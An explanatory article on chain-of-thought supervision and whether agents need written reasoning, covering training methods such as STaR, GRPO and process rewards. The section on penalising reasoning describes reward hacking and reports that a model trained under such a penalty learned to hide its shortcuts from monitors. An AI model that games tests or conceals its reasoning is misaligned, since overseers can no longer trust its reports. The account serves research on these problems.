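# Chain-of-thought supervision and whether language models need explicit reasoning to be general agents

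## What chain-of-thought supervision is and what "needing reasoning" can mean

Chain-of-thought supervision is a way of training a language model on the written steps that lead to an answer, as well as on the answer. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given an arithmetic problem, it can write just the number or write out some working first. The working often helps a great deal on hard problems, and developers now build much of their training around it. They also put language models in charge of software that books, buys, searches and writes code on a person's behalf. Researchers disagree about whether such a model has to write its reasoning down or could simply act. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "has to" means.

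### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. In the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) trace the path of a token through a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. Each token first becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a small network then reworks each vector separately. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had twelve layers. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one.

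A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces one token. That token is added to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Each pass computes P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones, and generating a paragraph takes a few hundred passes.

The repetition gives the model more sequential steps of computation, as well as a longer output. Each pass has a fixed number of layers, and within a pass information never moves from a later layer back to an earlier one. A longer prompt therefore gives the pass more material to process but no more steps. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, describe the written tokens as links between passes: a model that writes T tokens has put its input through T passes in sequence. If a late layer has worked out that a sum comes to 140, the early layers can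 use that result only after the model has written "140" and read it back in. How much a model can compute in one pass, before it has to write anything down, is a separate question, both mathematical and experimental.

### Prompting, training and rewarding

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps, in words or symbols, that a model writes before its answer or action. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made the term standard. One of its examples asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. A model can reply "11", or it can first write that two cans of three make six and that five plus six is eleven. When models gave the answer first and the steps afterwards, accuracy was about the same as with no steps. This fits how models generate text, because the passes that produce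 the answer cannot use steps that have not been written yet.

There are several ways to get a model to write such steps, and only some of them are supervision.

Prompting is the form of chain-of-thought supervision that takes the least work, and it leaves the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) unchanged. Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand and placed them before each new question. On GSM8K, a collection of math word problems, this more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models they tried, while models well below 100 billion parameters gained nothing.

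Training a model on reasoning steps is an older idea than prompting it to produce them. A developer collects problems with written solutions and adjusts the model's parameters until it reproduces the solutions token by token, including the working. This is supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the simplest form of chain-of-thought supervision. Wei and colleagues cite examples from 2017 and 2021. They turned to prompting partly because good written solutions were expensive to collect in bulk.

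Training can also reward only results. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a checker looks only at the answer, and training makes the chains that led to right answers more likely. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that nobody supervises the steps directly in this phase; training shapes them only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. They contrast this outcome reward with process supervision, in which the developer shapes the reasoning itself, for instance by favouring valid steps or a shorter chain. Process supervision is chain-of-thought supervision, but outcome reward strictly is not, even though it may change the chain a great deal. This matters to the larger dispute because a model that learned to reason under outcome reward is evidence that writing steps helps to get results, but not that anyone had to supply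 the steps.

### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it act, developers place it in a loop. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, describes the usual setup. A control program called the harness gives the model the task and the history so far. The model either declares the task finished or replies with a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a function such as reading an email or making a bank transfer. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. This cycle of observing, possibly reasoning, and acting is called the agent loop.

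The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues describes an agentic large language model (LLM) as an LLM plus a harness. The harness does a lot, because the model by itself retains nothing from one call to the next. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, describe the model as the core component of a larger system with memory and a set of permitted actions. The core of an agent, then, makes the choices, while the other parts store, fetch and execute. Developers can often replace those parts without changing the model. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) likewise describes generalist agents as a shared core with modular tools and memory.

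Reasoning can be another kind of action in this loop. *ReAct* (2022), which introduced a widely used format for agents, expands the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a "thought", doesn't change the outside world or return an observation, but it stays in the text the model reads at its next step.

In this invented example, an airline has cancelled a traveller's morning flight from Denver to Boston, and an agent has to rebook her. She wants to arrive by six that evening with two suitcases and spend no more than $150 extra, including bag fees. The agent can look up reservations, search for direct and one-stop flights, cancel and book. It also has the airline's rules, under which each paid bag costs $50, an economy fare includes one free bag and a basic economy fare includes none. The tools and the kind of rules come from the airline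 tasks in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer service agents.

In the version without reasoning, the model's first output is a call to look up the reservation. It then searches for direct flights and finds one, which lands at 7:10. Next it searches for one-stop flights and finds two that land in time. The one through Chicago has only basic economy seats, for $60 extra, and the one through Atlanta has economy seats for $90 extra. The model immediately books the Atlanta flight with one paid bag. This is correct, because Atlanta costs $140 with one paid bag and Chicago costs $160 with two. But the model wrote neither total, so any comparison it made took place inside the forward passes that produced the booking.

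In the version with reasoning, the model gets the same search results but writes a few lines before booking. It notes that the direct flight is too late. The Chicago option looks cheaper but needs two paid bags, so it comes to 60 + 100 = 160, which is over the limit. Atlanta needs only one, so it comes to 90 + 50 = 140. The model then makes the same booking as in the other version, and the airline's systems receive the same calls. Yao and colleagues score an agent by checking that the airline's final database is correct and that the agent told the customer what it needed to, so either version could earn full marks.

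Even without reasoning, the agent uses many forward passes, because every tool call is several tokens long. Each call and its result stay in the history, where later passes can use them. When the agent searches for direct flights first and one-stop flights second, it has already split the problem into parts. Removing the chain of thought therefore removes one way to pass intermediate results forward, but the agent can still do so through its tool calls and their results. Findings about what a model can do in one pass therefore do not directly apply to an agent that takes twenty steps.

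### What makes an agent general

An agent that only rebooks flights is hardly general, but sources differ on how much more the word requires. *Sapien* uses "general-purpose" loosely, for commercial assistants designed to handle a wide range of everyday tasks from simple instructions. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) is stricter and requires each version of its agents to enter every test environment unchanged, with no tailoring to the task. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) defines a generalizable agent as one that performs consistently well across instructions, tasks and environments, especially ones that differ from the data used to fine-tune it.

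Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give a mathematical definition. A goal in their framework can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as cancelling the old reservation, booking a new one and then telling the traveller. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. An agent counts as general up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if for every goal ψ of at most that depth

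P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves ψ).

With δ = 0.1, if the best possible agent could complete the rebooking 80% of the time, a general agent must complete it at least 72% of the time. It must also reach at least 90% of the best possible success rate on every other goal in the set. No commercial assistant is guaranteed to meet this demanding standard. Richens and colleagues prove that any agent meeting it for goals of more than one step has learned a predictive model of its environment, whose accuracy depends on n and δ. The theorem is about what the agent must have learned, so it holds whether or not the agent writes out any reasoning.

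Others treat generality as a matter of degree. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose a scale from G.0 (no ability in any domain) to G.5 (the full range of human cognitive tasks). AlphaGo is at G.1 because it plays only Go. A G.3 system succeeds in several domains that require different abilities. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, contrasts this scale with an earlier scheme that classified systems as either narrow or general.

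The most useful definition for the question about reasoning is a middle one, in which a general agent is a system that can pursue many kinds of goal over many steps, including in settings it was not trained on. This definition deliberately does not require reasoning. If it required planning, and planning meant writing out a plan, then agents would need written reasoning by definition and there would be nothing left to investigate. Of the seven definitions of an AI agent that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect, three mention planning, while the oldest, from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, requires only that the agent perceive its environment and act on it.

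### Four claims about necessity

"Agents need reasoning" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. The following sections test all four.

"Needing reasoning" can mean that no system could do the task without written steps. This is false for the cancelled trip, because an ordinary search program could list every connection, add the fees and book the cheapest one that meets the limits, all without writing a sentence. The claim is more plausible for general agents, because nobody can write a search program for every task in advance. It also has some mathematical support. A proof by He and colleagues shows that on certain tasks no transformer of fixed depth can keep its accuracy once its chain of thought is removed, however it was trained, but the proof doesn't cover systems with a different design.

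A more modest claim is that current models cannot do the task without a chain of thought. This is a claim about particular systems at a particular date, and a new model can overturn it. The obvious test is to measure no-CoT performance, which is how often the model succeeds when it must act without writing any reasoning first. Watching agents reason is not enough to show that they need to. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do it. An agent may write three paragraphs out of habit before booking the same Atlanta flight it would have booked without them. They add that much existing evidence does not distinguish between the two. Removing the chain of thought is also an imperfect test, since a model that learned to rely on written steps may do worse without them than a model trained from the start to act directly.

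Written steps might also be necessary in training but not in use. A developer could train a model on thousands of worked examples of rebookings, with all the fees added up in writing, and then train it to produce the booking alone. If it still chose Atlanta, it would no longer need to write the steps it had learned from. However, the proof by He and colleagues shows that no amount of training will let a model do without the chain on tasks that require more sequential work than a fixed number of passes can do. So written steps could be needed only in training for rebooking a flight, but also in use for a long calculation.

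The last possibility is that the task needs serial computation, but not words. In the trip example, the agent has to add the bag fees before it can compare the totals. These steps could be written in private symbols, or they could stay inside the network and never become text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how long a computation a model can carry out between one readable point and the next. The paper expects that recurrence, in which a network feeds its internal state back into itself, would allow longer computations and so reduce the need for written reasoning. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI built its Astra model with a technique of this type, along with the reply from OpenAI's chief scientist that Astra's depth is within a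 factor of two of GPT-4's. If this fourth claim is right, an agent needs somewhere to keep its intermediate results, and written text is the place that the standard transformer happens to provide.

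## How models are trained on reasoning traces

A model that can store intermediate results in text still has to learn which results are worth writing. Developers can train it on worked examples, or let it attempt problems and reward successful attempts, and most current reasoning models are trained both ways. *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning* (Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order, in which fine-tuning on written traces first teaches the model a format and basic skills, and reinforcement learning then makes it favour the traces that lead to correct answers.

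### Learning from written solutions

In the oldest method, people write the steps. In 2017, Ling and colleagues collected about 100,000 algebra problems with written explanations and trained a model to produce the explanation before the answer. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues similarly wrote out the steps of an algorithm as text and trained transformers to reproduce them in a "scratchpad" before answering.

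Call the question x, the tokens of the trace r₁…rₘ and the tokens of the answer y₁…yₖ. Fine-tuning on answers alone minimises

L_answer(θ) = −Σⱼ log p_θ(yⱼ | x, y₁…yⱼ₋₁)

Fine-tuning on the trace as well minimises

L_trace(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(rₜ | x, r₁…rₜ₋₁) − Σⱼ log p_θ(yⱼ | x, r, y₁…yⱼ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and p_θ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next in the example. A token given 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 10% adds about 2.3. Training adjusts θ to reduce the total. The second loss has an extra sum over the reasoning steps, and the model predicts the answer with those steps included in its input.

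Nye and colleagues use the sum 29 + 57 as an example. With answer-only training, the target is the two tokens "8" and "6". The model must produce the 8 first, but the 8 depends on a carry from the ones column, so a single forward pass has to handle both columns. The scratchpad version starts with the ones column, where 9 plus 7 gives 6, carry 1. Then 2 plus 5 plus the carry gives 8, and the model copies out 86. Each token now needs only a small calculation on text already written. The loss is also more informative, because it penalizes a missed carry at the carry itself.

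"Show Your Work" trained models on 100,000 additions of up to eight digits. Without a scratchpad of intermediate steps, even the largest model tested on this task, with a billion parameters, failed to learn addition. With one, models above a certain size succeeded and could also do some sums of nine and ten digits. On polynomials, a fine-tuned model got 50.7% right with the scratchpad and 31.8% without. The scratchpad did worse at predicting the output of real Python programs when there were only 374 programming tasks to train on, scoring 5% against 10% for direct prediction. Those traces listed every executed line and the value of every variable, which is a lot of formatting to learn from so few examples. Adding programs that the model itself had generated improved the scratchpad version considerably and made direct prediction worse.

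If a trace has 500 tokens and the answer has two, more than 99% of the terms in the trace loss come from the trace, so the model mostly learns to write similar traces. The loss also counts an equally valid solution by another route as an error. During training, the model predicts each step from correct earlier steps, but in use it has to continue from its own steps, even when they are wrong.

### Letting the model write its own traces

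Many problems come with an answer but no written solution. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses such problems to train a model on reasoning traces it writes itself, starting from a large set of questions with answers and only about ten worked examples. The model sees the worked examples and writes a trace for every question. The developer keeps the traces that reach the right answer. For the questions it got wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer shown as a hint. If the new trace ends in that answer, the developer adds it to the training set without the hint, as if the model had found the solution unaided.

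One round on four invented additions might go like this:

| Problem | First attempt | Attempt with the answer shown | Goes into the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 14 | 37, right | – | first trace |
| 41 + 36 | 77, right | – | first trace |
| 29 + 57 | 76, carry forgotten | 86, carry included | second trace, without the hint |
| 68 + 75 | 133, carry forgotten | 133 again | nothing |

The developer then fine-tunes on the three surviving traces, and the new model attempts all four problems in the next round. Each round of fine-tuning starts again from the original pretrained model, which reduces overfitting. The trace for 29 + 57 matters most because it is the only one with a carry. Without the hint, the model would train only on sums it could already do, and Zelikman and colleagues found that a model trained in a loop without hints eventually stops solving new problems.

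The loss is the same trace loss as before, applied to the filtered set. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) writes that set as {(x, r̂, y)}, where r̂ is a trace that the model generated and whose final answer ŷ equals the true answer y. Zelikman and colleagues show that the filter is also a simple form of reinforcement learning. If J is the expected number of problems the model gets right, then the direction in which to change the parameters is

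∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p_θ(r̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ) ]

The term 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) is one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, so multiplying by it removes failed attempts, as the filter does. STaR only approximates this formula, because it uses the model's most likely trace for each problem instead of sampling many, and it takes several training steps on the same batch.

The experiments used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. At first it got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right, even with worked examples in the prompt. After 16 rounds of STaR it scored 89.5% on sums of one to five digits, while a version trained on answers alone scored 76.3%. The comparison somewhat favours STaR because it drew 10,000 problems from a pool of 50,000 in every round, while the answer-only model had 10,000 examples in total. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR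 scored 72.5%, which was 12.5 points above answer-only training and about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

The filter checks only the last line. In the 68 + 75 case, a trace that repeated the faulty column addition and then copied 143 from the hint would have passed. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess preceded by plausible text passes one time in five.

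### Borrowing traces from a stronger model

A model that teaches itself can only learn from traces it is able to produce. Distillation gets around this by taking them from a better model, the teacher. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, write the objective as

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ, rᵢ | xᵢ)

where a teacher such as DeepSeek-R1 has written each trace rᵢ. This is the scratchpad loss again, in a more compact form. The student is usually much smaller than the teacher, with perhaps 3 to 32 billion parameters. The datasets can be small too: s1K, a popular one, has 1,000 questions. The traces, however, can be very long, and developers typically cut them off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens.

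A long trace from a reasoning model contains dead ends and repeated checks, and the plain loss trains the student to reproduce them. Hwang and colleagues deleted the middle of each trace. For a 32-billion-parameter student trained on s1K, the average over three benchmarks rose from 73.5 to 75.2. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, a mathematics contest with only 30 problems, although two smaller students trained on another dataset also improved on average.

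Sarwar and colleagues reorganised the traces instead. They split each one at words like "Wait" and "Hmm", and had a larger model summarise every piece in a sentence or two. The student model learned to alternate between scratch work and conclusions. It scored up to 8.08% better on reasoning benchmarks than a student trained on the original traces for the same million problems. Some of the gain could come from the summaries, which amount to extra teaching from another model. After a second round of training, the student could also discard each piece of scratch work once it had written the conclusion. This reduced the memory needed for the text by 85% on average, but performance on mathematical tasks dropped by 8.67%.

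### Rewarding right answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses outcome reward, so it needs a program that can check results but no traces to imitate. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) gives the usual examples: a symbolic mathematics package for calculations, and a compiler or a set of tests for code. The reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 for an incorrect one, often with a small extra reward for following the required format.

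A reward of 1 is hard to interpret by itself, because the problem may have been easy. A common solution is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* in 2024. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's score depends on how it compares with the others. For a group of G attempts with rewards R₁…R_G, the advantage of attempt i is

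Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Take the cancelled trip to Boston again, where Chicago has the lower fare but only Atlanta stays within the $150 limit once the bags are paid for ($140 against $160). Suppose the model makes four attempts:

1. It writes both totals and chooses Atlanta. Reward 1.
2. It compares only the fares and chooses Chicago. Reward 0.
3. It overlooks Atlanta's free bag, gets $190 and decides that no flight fits. Reward 0.
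4. It writes that Atlanta is a big airport with plenty of flights, and chooses Atlanta. Reward 1.

The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Leaving aside some safeguards that keep each change small, training then moves the parameters in the direction

(1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(oᵢ,ₜ | x, oᵢ,₁…oᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

where oᵢ is everything the model wrote in attempt i, reasoning and answer together. Every token in attempts 1 and 4 becomes more likely, and every token in attempts 2 and 3 less likely. The line about Atlanta's big airport gets exactly as much credit as the correct sum.

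The reasoning changes even though no one grades the individual steps. Over thousands of bookings, attempts that add up the fees succeed more often than attempts that go by the size of the airport, so adding up fees receives more positive advantages. Going by airport size happens to work on this trip but fails on others. According to Raschka, a reward of this kind was enough in DeepSeek-R1 to teach a model to backtrack and correct itself.

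If attempt 4 had chosen Chicago, only one of the four would have been right. The correct attempt's advantage would be +1.73 and the others would get −0.58 each, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing. STaR also gets nothing from a problem the model always fails, which is why it needs the hint. But STaR drops failed attempts, whereas GRPO uses them to make similar attempts less likely.

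Researchers have also tried applying reinforcement learning to text that has no answer to check, such as textbook derivations. In next-chunk reasoning, the model reads part of a text, writes a trace and is rewarded according to how well the trace helps it predict the next part. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* compares this with ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of such texts and long reasoning traces. Both kinds of model then went through reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The fine-tuned models ended up clearly more accurate and needed less than a sixtieth of the training compute. Models that scored higher before this last stage did not reliably score higher after it, so it is risky to judge a set of traces by the results of fine-tuning alone.

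### Rewarding the steps

Process rewards are meant to distinguish correct answers reached by sound reasoning from those reached by faulty reasoning. In an early study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on each step with rewards for the final answer alone. On grade-school problems, rewarding only the answer produced about as many correct answers and required less labelling. To get correct steps as well, they needed human feedback on the steps or a reward model that had learned to imitate it. Their best method reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in earlier work.

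Lightman and colleagues went further in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), using harder competition problems and about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of those probabilities, so one step rated as probably wrong gives the whole solution a low score. They then generated many solutions to each problem and selected the one the reward model scored highest. The selected solution was correct for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. They tested the reward model only on selecting finished solutions and did not use it to train the model that wrote them.

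Human labels are costly, and a learned reward model makes mistakes. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, avoid both by working in domains where a program can check each step. Their main example is chess. They first fine-tune a model on 10,000 synthetic traces, which discuss three candidate moves in a fixed format and state what each move captures, how play might continue and how likely it is to win. Because the format is fixed, simple rules can extract every claim and compare it with the analysis of a chess engine. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

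R = R_form + R_acc + λ Σₖ wₖ rₖ

R_form rewards keeping to the format, and R_acc rewards the quality of the chosen move. Each rₖ, between 0 and 1, measures how accurate the claims of type k are, and λ sets how much the reasoning counts overall. The weights wₖ change during training. Each is proportional to exp((1 − μₖ)/T), where μₖ is the model's recent average on claims of type k, with a minimum so that no type drops out. If the model averages 0.95 on captures and 0.45 on winning chances, and T is 0.5, the weights are about 0.27 and 0.73, so most of the reasoning reward depends on winning chances, where the model is less accurate.

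Kim and colleagues compared this with rewarding only outcomes, on chess and on the math word problems of GSM8K. The figures below are percentages. The chess model had 8 billion parameters and the GSM8K model had 0.6 billion.

| Training | Best chess move found | Move agrees with the model's own analysis | GSM8K answers right | GSM8K answer agrees with the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 21.2 | 96.1 | 44.6 | 82.1 |
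| Then outcome reward | 53.4 | 72.1 | 76.0 | 62.1 |
| Then outcome and step rewards | 53.6 | 97.8 | 76.3 | 88.9 |

Outcome reward more than doubled the number of best moves the model found, but its choices often contradicted its written analysis. In over a quarter of positions, it chose a move other than the one it had just rated highest. A second model of similar size did so in nearly 70% of positions. Step rewards corrected the reasoning but left accuracy almost unchanged. On GSM8K, they also raised the share of correct arithmetic steps from 65.8% to 90.5%, with hardly any effect on the answers.

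If a model contradicts its own figures and still finds good moves, at least part of its choice must come from computation that the trace does not record. This counts against the idea that a sound written argument produces the right answer. Step rewards made the traces much more useful to someone checking them, but they did little to improve results, at least with small models on these two tasks.

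### Penalising what the chain admits

Kim and colleagues reward claims for being true. A developer might also be tempted to penalise a chain for revealing bad intentions. Models in training sometimes find shortcuts, known as reward hacks, that earn the reward without doing the task. A coding agent might, for example, write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs. Since models often mention the shortcut in their reasoning first, a penalty on such passages looks like an easy fix. In symbols, the reward becomes

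R = R_outcome − β · D(r)

where D(r) measures how much the trace r looks like planning a shortcut and β is the size of the penalty. The model can lower D by giving up the shortcut, or by taking it and not mentioning it. Only the second option keeps whatever the shortcut earns.

Google accidentally applied a penalty like this when a training penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes there. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, which would have suggested to anyone judging the run by its reasoning that the problem was going away. However, the features of solutions that go with hacking became 26%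 more common, and the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible. The model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty suppressed such mentions in the other run. The evidence is limited, however, because this was a small existing run that did not feed into any production model. The figures also don't show what happened when the model hacked without mentioning it. Those shortcuts may not have needed written planning, or the planning may have continued in words that the search for hacking terms did not catch.

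How easily this happens may depend on how much control a model has over its chain of thought. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points to Google's figures and reports that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores higher on a test of this control than any current model. The test did not exist when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, so nobody knew this at the time.

### Training a model to reason more or less

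Many models now let the user choose how much they reason. Raschka counted roughly five or six effort settings for each size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. Such a setting can be little more than a phrase in the prompt, but the model has to be trained to adjust how much it reasons in response.

Fine-tuning can teach it. The developer collects long traces, short traces and bare answers, labels each with a setting e, and minimises

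L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p_θ(rᵢ, yᵢ | xᵢ, eᵢ)

The same trace loss can train a model to reason or answer directly on request, with a flag added to the prompt. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of open models, on a mix of examples that contained reasoning and examples whose reasoning block was empty. A short flag in the prompt showed which kind to produce, so one set of parameters learned to do both. The 2025 Qwen3 Technical Report adds that the model could also answer when the software cut its reasoning short and told it to, though Alibaba had not trained it for that.

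Reinforcement learning can put a price on length. In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck tell the model how many tokens to use and reward it with

R = 1(ŷ = y) − α · |n_target − n|

where n is the number of tokens it actually wrote. They set α to 0.0003. With a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer after 1,000 tokens earns 1, and a correct answer after 1,500 earns 0.85. A wrong answer of exactly the right length earns 0, so the model still does better to be right and somewhat too long. By the definition that Korbak and colleagues use, this is process supervision, since the reward depends on a property of the chain itself. But it doesn't matter to the reward what the chain contains.

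Kim and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on chess with outcome rewards and varied the maximum trace length. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model settled on traces of about 200 tokens. With 2,048, it reached similar accuracy but often produced long, largely useless lists of legal moves. With 512, training failed to converge, even though that limit is more than twice the trace length the model settled on under the 1,024-token limit. The model seems to have needed more tokens to discover a good way of reasoning than to carry it out.

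## The case that written reasoning is what makes a general agent

The chess model in the last experiment only had to play chess. A general agent also has to handle tasks unlike the ones it trained on, and some of the researchers who built today's agents think written reasoning is what made this possible. In their view, a model that reasons in words can apply what it learned from text to an unfamiliar game or website, while a model that only acts has to learn each one from scratch.

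### A thought as a kind of action

Shunyu Yao, a co-author of ReAct who was then working at OpenAI, makes the argument most directly in *The Second Half* (2025). He describes CALM, an agent he built in 2019 by fine-tuning GPT-2. He then used reinforcement learning to train it on text-based games, in which the player types commands such as "open chest 3 with key 1". CALM needed millions of training steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not help it with new ones. Reinforcement learning usually had this limitation. OpenAI had used it on the video game Dota and on a robotic hand, but an agent trained in one domain did not transfer to another.

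People can play a new game reasonably well straight away. Yao thinks this is because they can reason as well as type commands. They can reason that the dungeon is dangerous, so they need a weapon, and that none is in sight but there may be one in chest 3, which is inside cabinet 2, and then go to cabinet 2.

As in ReAct, Yao counts a thought as an action that changes nothing outside the agent. In classical reinforcement learning, thoughts are a terrible thing to add to an agent's choices because there are infinitely many of them. If one box holds $1 million and another is empty, a random choice between them is worth $500,000 on average. With 98 more empty boxes it is worth $10,000, and with infinitely many it is worth nothing. Similarly, an agent that started with no knowledge would waste nearly all its time on useless thoughts.

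Yao's answer to the puzzle is that a language model has already seen these empty boxes in all kinds of games and has learned which ones help it find the money. The analogy leaves out that a thought doesn't use up the agent's turn. If a thought raises the chance of picking the right box from 50% to 90%, it is worth $400,000, even though its own box is empty. The hard part is finding that thought among all the others, which pre-training on text makes possible.

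Yao gives no formula, but one can write the idea down. If s is the situation, z a thought and a an action, the probability that the agent takes the action is

π(a | s) = Σ_z p(z | s) · p(a | s, z)

CALM had to learn the policy π(a | s) directly for each game. An agent that thinks can build this policy from two parts. The first, p(z | s), is the probability of thinking "I need a weapon" in a dangerous dungeon, a thought that appears in plenty of stories. The second, p(a | s, z), is the probability of going to cabinet 2 after writing that a weapon may be there, which takes hardly any knowledge of the game. A model can learn both from ordinary text, so reasoning could carry knowledge into an environment where the agent has never trained, or as Yao puts it, "language generalizes through reasoning in agents". The agent can also think for longer about harder decisions.

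Yao concludes that researchers had their priorities backwards. They worked mostly on learning algorithms, less on environments and hardly at all on what the agent knew beforehand. He argues that the choice of algorithm may matter least once a model has language pre-training and can reason as one of its actions.

This explains well why thinking in words would help a language model in an unfamiliar place, but it is less convincing as an argument that nothing else would. Yao apologises for not fully making sense of the matter and calls the story about the boxes intuitive. CALM lacked written thoughts, but it also relied on GPT-2, which was tiny by later standards, and a much larger model might go to cabinet 2 without writing anything. Both sides can agree that the knowledge comes from pre-training, but not on whether a model has to put it into words before acting on it.

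There is also some doubt about how far reasoning transfers to new tasks. In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested language models on algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages and found that the models' reasoning overfitted its training data and transferred poorly. By contrast, Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize*, written when o1 and R1 were the leading reasoning models, predicted that models trained to reason step by step on code and mathematics would improve elsewhere too. It argued that working in steps helps a model manage complexity.

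### Reasoning in the design of an agent

The idea that an agent should act on its own memory as well as on the world is much older than language models. Sumers and colleagues trace it to systems made of if-then rules, such as a thermostat that turns on the furnace when the temperature drops below 70 degrees. In Soar, a well-known architecture of this kind, a working memory holds the agent's observations, goals and intermediate results. Rules that match the memory's contents propose and rank actions, and the agent takes the highest-ranked one. That action may move a motor or only change the memory. Such agents could only work in domains that logic could describe, and people had to write all the rules.

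Sumers, Yao and colleagues keep this architecture but replace the handwritten rules with a language model. Reasoning becomes an internal action in which the model reads working memory and writes new text into it. Retrieval brings in text from long-term memory, and learning stores text there. In each cycle the agent proposes one or more actions, evaluates them if there are several, and carries one out. For the traveller stranded in Denver, the agent might retrieve the airline's bag rules, add up the fees by reasoning, and then book the flight, which is an external action. Because the model in effect writes its own rules as it goes, the agent can handle cases its designers did not foresee.

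However, the architecture doesn't require reasoning. Sumers and colleagues fit SayCan into it, though this 2022 robot system has no internal actions. SayCan scores every action on a limited list, partly by the probabilities the language model gives them, and carries out the one with the highest score. Sumers and colleagues call it a language agent and keep the term "cognitive" for agents that also manage their internal state. They explain where reasoning fits and why a designer would want it, but they don't test what happens without it.

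*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning models such as o1 and R1 to people in think-aloud studies, who voice their thoughts while solving a problem. The comparison only partly supports the case for written reasoning, since people who solve a problem aloud can often solve it silently too.

### The record since models learned to reason

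Supporters can also argue from history that agents became broadly useful only after developers trained models to reason. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that a mid-2023 project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced the company it could scale up the training of reasoning models. He describes this as unlocking the ability of pretrained models "to form their own chains of thought". Three years later, he writes, reasoning models operate computers, work with people and with each other, and carry out research projects.

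ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, also treats this as a turning point, and considers AI reasoning systems "on par with the invention of LLMs". But Pachocki says OpenAI has tried to reward only the results of the reasoning, not the reasoning itself, so this history isn't evidence that developers must supervise the steps.

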